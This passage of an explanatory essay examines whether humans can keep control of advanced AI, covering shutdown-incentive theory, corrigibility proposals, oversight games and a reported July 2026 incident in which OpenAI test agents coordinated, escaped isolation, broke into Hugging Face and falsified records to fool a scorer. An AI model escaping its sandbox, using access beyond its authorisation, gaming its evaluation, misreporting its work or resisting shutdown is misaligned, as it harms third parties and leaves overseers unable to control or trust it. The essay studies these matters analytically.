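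### Perpetual safety, and bridges that stay up

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared lasting control of superintelligence to perpetual motion, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". He argued that it would be the most complex software ever written, and that it would have to work on the first try and then run without bugs for a hundred years or more.

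The comparison is vivid but proves little. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work forever without fuel, but no known law of nature sets a minimum failure rate for software. Most bugs are not catastrophes, either. Lex Fridman, the interviewer, pointed out that making a model do something unintended is a long way from making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with what a system can do, so a bug in a system able to affect all of humanity could harm all of humanity.

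Engineers build bridges without the kind of proof that Yampolskiy asks for. They have no procedure that determines, for every possible structure, whether it would fall down. They use designs they understand, allow for heavier loads than they expect, and inspect the bridge as it ages. Some bridges still collapse, but people cross them without asking for such a proof. On this view, an AI system needs a good safety margin and regular inspection, and the lack of a universal proof doesn't matter.

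The analogy works well for the hospital's dosing software, but less well for an agent that looks for ways around obstacles, because wind does not seek out a bridge's weak points. Yampolskiy said in the 2024 interview that people can keep up "for a while", but that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one gap. Banks face that problem too, and they survive with imperfect security because they can usually recover from a theft. Recovery might be impossible if a superintelligence escaped control. Much therefore depends on how likely such a failure is each year and whether that likelihood changes.

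### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1% every year. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one illustrates the long-run argument. The probability of getting through 100 years without such a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 years it is about one in 23,000. If the yearly risk stays constant, Yampolskiy is right that success for a few years, or a few generations of models, gives no lasting security.

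The result is very different if the risk falls over time. Suppose it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade. The probability of getting through the century is then about 82%, and it stays near 82% over any longer period because the later risks add little. About half of the total risk comes in the first decade.

| Yearly chance of failure | No failure after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
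|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every decade | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles every decade | 90% | 4% | Almost 0% |

All three cases look the same for the first ten years, so a good safety record over that time would not show people which case they were in.

A risk that never reaches zero therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable. Even when failure is certain eventually, it can be too far off to matter. If the chance of failure were 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, failure would be certain eventually, but the probability of lasting a million years would still be about 87%.

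Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on what a real impossibility proof would have to show, for example that an AI system cannot modify itself many times with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". The theorems about halting and harm show only that no procedure sorts all programs correctly, which is compatible with a yearly risk that rises, falls or stays the same.

Engineers learn from accidents what to fix, as they have in aviation. Koçak and colleagues paraphrase LeCun as arguing that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. But each generation of AI can do more than the last, and more developers may be running such systems. If ten developers each run a 0.1% risk, the combined risk is about 1%. Yampolskiy thinks the gap in ability between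 AI and humans will eventually become too wide for any countermeasure, so he wants people never to build general superintelligence.

Aviation became safer because investigators could study the wreckage after a crash while other aircraft kept flying. Nobody could learn this way from a failure that permanently ended human control. Engineers would have to reduce the risk by learning from tests, small accidents and near misses, which they can do only if they can stop a misbehaving system and examine it.

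## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept being stopped

The obvious way to stop a misbehaving AI system is to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable agent might prevent this, so several researchers have looked for goals that would give it a reason to let people switch it off.

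### Why a goal-seeking machine would avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the problem by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot fetches coffee successfully 99% of the time when nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is then about 79%, and it rises back to 99% if the robot disables the switch first. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

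Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Staying on would help the agent get the coffee but conflict with that respect, so whether it resists shutdown depends on how much weight it gives each goal. He adds that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. The coffee argument therefore identifies a reason for an agent to resist shutdown, but it can't show how often that reason would outweigh the others.

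### Acting, asking or switching off

The off-switch game has two players, a person and a robot with a plan. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, which includes disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the person the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is, so her decision gives it information.

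For example, an AI agent that looks after a clinic's database might plan to merge 500 patient records that look like duplicates. The merge is worth +10 to the clinic if they are duplicates and −10 if they belong to different patients. Switching off is worth 0. The agent's program assigns a probability *p* of at least one half to the merge being good. The clinic's manager misjudges the merge with the same probability *e* whether it is good or bad.

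- If the agent acts, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which equals 10(2*p* − 1).
- If it defers, a good merge goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. The expected value is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which equals 10(*p* − *e*).

Deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the agent would be wrong if it went ahead. So the agent defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

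| Agent's confidence in the merge | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a manager who never errs | Value of deferring to one who errs 10% of the time | Manager's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot can never do better than defer to a person who never errs, and that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot has any doubt about whether its plan is good. A robot with no doubt defers only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain.

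The person's choice also has to depend on whether the plan is good. If the manager decided by flipping a coin, deferring to her would be worth half as much as acting, and the agent would have no reason to wait for her decision.

### A machine surer than its overseer

The table implies that as an agent grows more confident, it tolerates less error from its overseer. A highly capable agent may therefore stop deferring to people even though their judgment hasn't changed.

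Sometimes people would want a machine to act without letting them stop it. If a clinic's agent really is right 95% of the time and its manager errs 10% of the time, the clinic does better when the agent acts without deferring to the manager. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off-switch.

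But *p* is the agent's own estimate, and it can be wrong. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that a merge is good, but such merges are good only 60% of the time. It acts, expecting a value of 9, and the clinic gets 2 on average. Deferring to the manager who errs 10% of the time would have yielded 5. She could have corrected the agent, but it is too confident to ask her.

Higher stakes make the agent more willing to defer. If a bad merge means a loss of 100 instead of 10, an agent that is 95% confident in the merge will defer to a person who is wrong up to about 34% of the time. People may also judge big decisions more carefully than small ones, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in one version of the game. But this helps only if the agent recognises that the stakes are high.

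Designers could try to keep the agent permanently in doubt, but too much doubt makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less sure than that gave it more reason to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A company that sells agents might therefore prefer confident ones.

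The game also assumes that the agent can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. If the clinic's agent could get the answer elsewhere, it might lock the manager out, compare the records with an insurer's, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

Corrigibility requires more than waiting while a human decides whether to switch the machine off. As Thorstad summarises a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair a broken shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

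Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no motive to resist shutdown, but it also has no motive to protect the switch.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved a theorem that helps explain why a better result is hard to get. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 30%, so it expects 8.2 units. If blocking the button cuts that chance to 5%, it expects 9.7, so it blocks the button. If the values of 10 and 4 were swapped,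 it would try to get the button pressed.

Thornley shows that any agent satisfying six conditions behaves like this whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. Most of the conditions are standard requirements of consistent choice and planning. The most disputed one is that the agent's preferences depend only on the results of its actions, not on whether it tampered with the button to achieve them.

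Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request would give it evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also count defying them as a drawback.

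This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem alone shows that dangerous machines will resist shutdown. But an agent that stops because a request gives it information is in the same position as the machine in the off-switch game. If it is confident enough that the person is mistaken, her request won't change its decision. An agent that counts defiance itself as a cost is more promising, but someone has to train it to do so, which Thornley argues would be difficult.

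Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar present another theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent that can choose to shut down in a situation unlike any it has met before. Many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training. If the agent has *n* other states it can keep returning to, at least *n* out of *n* + 1 of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals do.

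Turning this into a forecast requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. Thorstad finds that implausible, because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Agents do sometimes learn the wrong goal, like the one that kept going to where the coin used to be, but that doesn't make every wrong goal equally likely. In the tests Thorstad reviews, some language models evaded a shutdown script, but most of this stopped when researchers gave clearer instructions.

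### Agents that do not compare long runs with short ones

Thornley's own proposal is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is exactly indifferent between them. For example, someone choosing between two careers may have no preference, and may still have none after one employer adds $100 to the salary. If she had been exactly indifferent, the $100 would have decided it. Most decision theory assumes that people have no such gaps in their preferences.

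Thornley wants agents to have this kind of gap in their preferences between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would prefer more coffee to less over a ten-minute run, but would have no preference between any ten-minute run and any twenty-minute run. The prospect of more coffee later would then give it no reason to avoid being switched off after ten minutes.

Researchers have tried this on trained systems, though only very simple ones. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds, small board-like environments where the agents collected coins and could step on a button to make the game last longer. The agents were rewarded for varying the length of the game at random while collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and they learned to do both almost perfectly.

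Thorstad objects that agents trained by this method achieve less. On a board where an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 10 in a long one, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 10. An agent trained by this method extends it half the time and averages 5.5, and the loss grows with the number of coins it could have reached. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

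But the willingness to stop early also makes the agent safe, so designers can't simply eliminate the unfinished work it causes. A laboratory might accept unfinished work from an agent that can break into computer networks, but a firm that wants its invoices done by Friday probably would not, especially if a rival's agent always finishes the job.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes conflict with two plausible principles for choosing between gambles. One of them, Independence, says that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles shouldn't change which is better. The paper favours giving up Independence. Real agents nearly always act under uncertainty, so a designer would need to decide which principle to drop before knowing how an agent with incomplete preferences would behave.

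### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi takes a different approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), making deference more important than the task. He first proves that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all of Soares's criteria in every situation of a certain type. In these situations, the agent can rewire its own reward to more than twice the most it could otherwise earn, and some catastrophes also earn it a positive reward. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because Nayebi built these incentives into the situations.

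His alternative gives the agent five separate goals, in strict order of importance:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The gaps between the weights are so large that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. In the clinic, an agent that is 95% confident would therefore defer even to a manager who errs 40% of the time, and the clinic would get an average of 5.5 instead of 9. This removes the awkward consequence of the off-switch game, but the result then depends on how good the manager's judgment is. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes, among other things, that the person switches the agent off whenever she has reason to expect its plan to do worse than stopping.

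For a single decision, the proof is convincing if the agent has these goals. Nayebi extends it to agents that take many steps and learn the five goals imperfectly, but the guarantee is then much weaker. His conditions on the weights can all hold only if the agent counts each step for less than an eleventh as much as the one before, whereas an agent that works for hours has to care about more than its next step. Even if the agent counts each step for a twelfth as much, his upper limit on the chance of failure over ten steps contains a factor of about 5.6 billion, so the errors in learning would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful.

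Nayebi suggests ways to measure how well current language models meet each goal, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. He supports the framework with proofs but has not trained an agent on it. Someone could tamper with a deployed agent to change its goals, and no general procedure can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave.

### When an agent should ask

It is impractical for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day to wait for approval before each one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that learns when to ask. At each step the agent either goes ahead or asks, while the person, without knowing which it has chosen, chooses to trust or oversee it. She can change the agent's action or shut it down only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee.

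Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by going ahead instead of asking, the person doesn't lose by it. This assumes that whatever either player gains by changing its own behaviour also shows up in a common measure, and that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the players the same reward, but then the theorem is almost trivial, because whatever helps one helps the other.

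In practice, the person's protection depends on how well a designer can align the two rewards. Overman and Bayati also consider players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to 0.1 per step, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the theorem guarantees only that the person loses no more than 40 when the agent stops asking. In their first experiment, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, so even a small mismatch could remove most of the protection.

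That experiment used a gridworld with lava on the agent's usual route. Asking carried a penalty of 0.1, overseeing another 0.1, and harm 50. If oversight always prevented the harm, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated person knew which moves were dangerous but not which way to go, so she replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. During training, unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero. The players also learned to intervene less, from about half of steps to about 28%.

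Overman and Bayati then trained two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, on 144 simulated office and household tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much to spend. Overman and Bayati report that the method reduced safety violations, but the second model played the human overseer, and they leave tests with real people to future work. A real overseer may get tired or approve requests without reading them.

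*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related game in which each side knows something the other doesn't. If the agent goes ahead without asking, it never sees whether the person would have intervened, so it learns nothing from her about what she wants. An agent that stops asking too early may therefore miss the evidence that it should have kept asking.

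### Overseers weaker than the systems they oversee

All these designs work better when the overseer makes few mistakes, but she may make more as the systems she oversees become more capable than she is. Some researchers hope that AI systems can help, with weaker models that people trust supervising stronger models that they don't. This is called scalable oversight.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tried to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. They measured general ability by Elo, a rating system from chess, using scores from a public website where people compare models' answers. With a gap of 400 points, people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about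 10 times out of 11.

They then estimated how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target. The chain succeeds only if every check does. The estimates below are for a target 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of checks for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
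|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The judge in Debate errs about 48% of the time, only slightly less than if she guessed. In the off-switch game, an agent would defer to such a judge only if its confidence in its plan were below about 52%.

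A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. In an evenly balanced game, where a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability each win half the time and both improve at the same rate, a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two links of 200 points gives her a 24% chance at each, or about 6% overall. If Guards have a 400-point head start, a single link across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time and two links succeed 58% of the time. With four links, the success rate falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail.

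Some trends were more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little or nothing. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, but this was because stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked, and that sabotage was no harder to detect. Designers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

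None of this gives a reliable probability that people would lose control of a real system. The estimates come from lines fitted to the results of simple games, and Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to deceive. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far behind the strongest systems. Engels and colleagues wanted the method repeated in more realistic settings, including the training of models and tests of the safeguards around them. Overman and Bayati's later work addresses the different problem of where to direct limited human attention. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* reports that they have also proposed using groups of human or AI supervisors to oversee a model that people don't fully trust.

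The oversight games are also harder for the overseer than the off-switch game, because Houdini is working against her. The clinic's agent has the same goal as the manager, so it could show her the matching birth dates and point out the three records it was unsure about. Its greater ability might then reduce her errors. An agent with a different goal could show her only the evidence that favours the merge. It could ask her permission every time, as a corrigible agent would, and still get her to approve the merge it wanted.

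## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to share. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents for hacking ability. They did not ask anyone before breaking in, an option that an agent in an oversight game always has.

Two reports published on 26 August give most of the details. OpenAI wrote one. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it.

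### From notes between agents to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It also turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal service they all used to download software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used it to help them reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board.

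On 27 June an automated alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents carried on until their activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator access. It closed the route they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July.

Within a day, agents had found a new way to leave messages. By 13 July about 1,200 of them, out of tens of thousands in the test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's live systems, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. They ran their own code in 41 places, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data.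 The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that the models also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

### How people found it and ended it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. When the defenders asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, guardrails meant to stop attackers blocked the work, so they turned to another model, GLM (Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal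 breach* (2026)).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained extensive control over a group of computers. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in, OpenAI's staff searched files the agents had stored and found Hugging Face credentials, including some that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI stopped the tests, announced on 21 July that it was responsible, and by 25 July had halted all use of the research model that drove most of the attack.

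So people did end the attack, but many of the agents had already stopped. METR found that a large share of them, including all the leading coordinators it identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process killed them.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR read the evidence differently. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they had gathered from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any answer they had not reached in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up this check, and METR believes the agents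 could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. The system found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive seemed to be the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

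These figures are rough. A "motive" is whatever an agent wrote in its reasoning before it acted. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the agents had misled its investigators. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. A LessWrong commenter on the report called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that air-crash investigators have.

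### The case for blaming use and trust

Much of the record supports the view that people trusted their safeguards too much. OpenAI gave its agents a goal, tools and a lot of time, and assumed that the isolation would hold. It had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Its staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

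The staff relied on the barriers around the agents, and they let the run continue after learning that agents were getting past the barriers. Automation bias is not quite the right name for this mistake, because nobody accepted a wrong answer from an agent.

OpenAI also gave the agents work that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A better test would have given the agents much less reason to look for a way around it.

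Stronger safeguards might have helped too. After the attack, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but the drop is large.

It would not necessarily make a large test safe. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way out, about 100 of them will. Cutting that chance a hundredfold reduces the expected number of escapes to one, but there is still a 63% probability that at least one agent escapes. When agents can share what they find, one escape may be enough for hundreds of others to follow.

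### The case for blaming the agents

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR describes one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

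Careless supervision let the agents do this, but it doesn't explain why they did. Some went well beyond their own tasks and volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the others. Recruiters pressured those who hesitated. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what the agent had done. These were small trials, and the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records when they check an agent's work.

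Closing one route did not end the behaviour either. The agents that ran after 7 July started with an empty message board but found other ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so that model's agents may have been repeating something they had learned.

The evidence about training is hard to assign to either side. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed off-limits systems increasingly often as training went on. People designed those rewards, so this was a human error, but nobody intended to teach this behaviour, and OpenAI measured the trend only after the attack. This is good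 evidence that current training can easily produce agents that pursue a goal past the limits people set, but it is not evidence that every capable agent must do so.

Other facts favour neither explanation. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Wiener's bottle factory also ruined its owner without malice. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. Nobody could have approved each action, but nobody was trying to, and stopping the whole run would not have required such approval. The attack is also weak evidence on whether agents resist being switched off, as the theory of shutdown incentives predicts. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the agents assumed there was a fault and waited.

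### Whether a machine this limited can go rogue

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think both sides misread such incidents. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Noema, 2026), they argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine that has general intelligence but can't see when following a command to the letter has become absurd. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense. Archer and Suhendra think this ability is what makes intelligence general, and that language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and cannot take responsibility for it. They therefore see apparent rebellion as a sign of AI's limits.

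The attack fits this description in one respect. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and broke into a company in the process, whereas a sensible employee would have reported that the task was impossible.

In other respects it fits badly, because the agents revised their ideas when the facts contradicted them. When their machines kept restarting, they first blamed memory errors, then dropped that explanation after others reported counterexamples. Some also asked whether the attack was ethical, and one refused to join. If Archer and Suhendra replied that an agent writing about its doubts is only extending another plot, their claim would be about whether the doubts are genuine, and would no longer predict what agents will do.

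The alleged contradiction also depends on Archer and Suhendra's definition of general intelligence. A brilliant accountant may spend years skillfully hiding her employer's losses without asking whether she should. They admit that people can act this thoughtlessly, so it is hard to see why a capable machine could not. If they are right that machines can *only* act this way, control becomes more urgent, because nobody can count on the machine to notice that something has gone wrong. They also grant that these systems pose risks, and they think people can control them.

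Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had drawn a far more alarming conclusion a month earlier. Her personal view, given in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), was that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months before. She expected that within another six months the most advanced agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought they might then use it to influence the training of later models and gradually gain control of the company.

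Nobody can measure half of a takeover, and every later step in this story is conjecture. Her comparison with earlier cases is better supported. Those typically involved single agents editing a test or looking up an answer, whereas here more than a thousand cooperated for days. She also pointed out that the agents made little effort to hide from people and could easily have tried harder. The latter is plausible, since they were already working on ways to falsify their records, but METR found no agent that tried to deceive a human investigator.

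### Other tests and other models

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, began a hacking test that also went wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. In its technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no resulting harm.

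These runs show that the behaviour occurs in more than one company's models and tests, but they don't show how common it is in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The lack of instructions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's agents had clearer limits and crossed them anyway.

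METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many runs went well. The laboratory tests in which models evaded a shutdown script also don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

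### What a stopped attack can show about control

Control failed in practice before people recovered it, but the attack cannot show that control is impossible in principle. To show that, people would have to have the information, time and authority to stop a system, try to stop it, and fail. OpenAI had enough information to stop the run on 27 June and chose not to. It shut the tests down when it did act, on 20 July, although it took until 29 July to find and switch off one last version of the research model.

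Their recovery doesn't show that control will hold against more capable agents, because the circumstances were favourable. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, drew attention by crashing a service, and were trying to fool a scorer rather than the people who might stop them. Even so, stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

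A list of detected incidents also does not show how many incidents people missed. METR's 44 cases imply about five undetected ones if investigators catch nine incidents in ten, and nearly 400 if they catch one in ten. OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its part in the attack if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and published what it knew.

OpenAI controlled the test and could have ended it at any time. Hugging Face had no part in designing it and did not know it was taking place, so it could only defend its own systems.

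## AI as normal technology: the case that ordinary controls are enough

Defences like Hugging Face's are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, the fullest argument that people can keep control of AI by ordinary means. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

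They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that shapes its own future. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan predicted a transformation of mental work comparable to the earlier one of physical work, but over decades, not months or years.

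### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the feared loss of control, more capable AI systems first gain more power and then act against people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, while those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can and therefore rely on alignment to prevent the second.

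Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to reorder its stock. The agent predicts demand better than any pharmacist, but it can buy from only three wholesalers and the bank enforces its monthly budget. A far more capable agent would have the same wholesalers and the same budget. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design.

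Limits are less reassuring when they consist of software, because breaking into software is itself a capability. OpenAI's agents got internet access they were not supposed to have. Persuasion could also weaken a limit, for example if the pharmacy's agent talked its manager into raising the budget.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become that persuasive. They argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that it will far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

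### Why use lags behind invention

A new AI method has little effect on society until someone turns it into a product and people change how they work. Electricity, for example, had barely raised measured productivity nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and retrain their workers.

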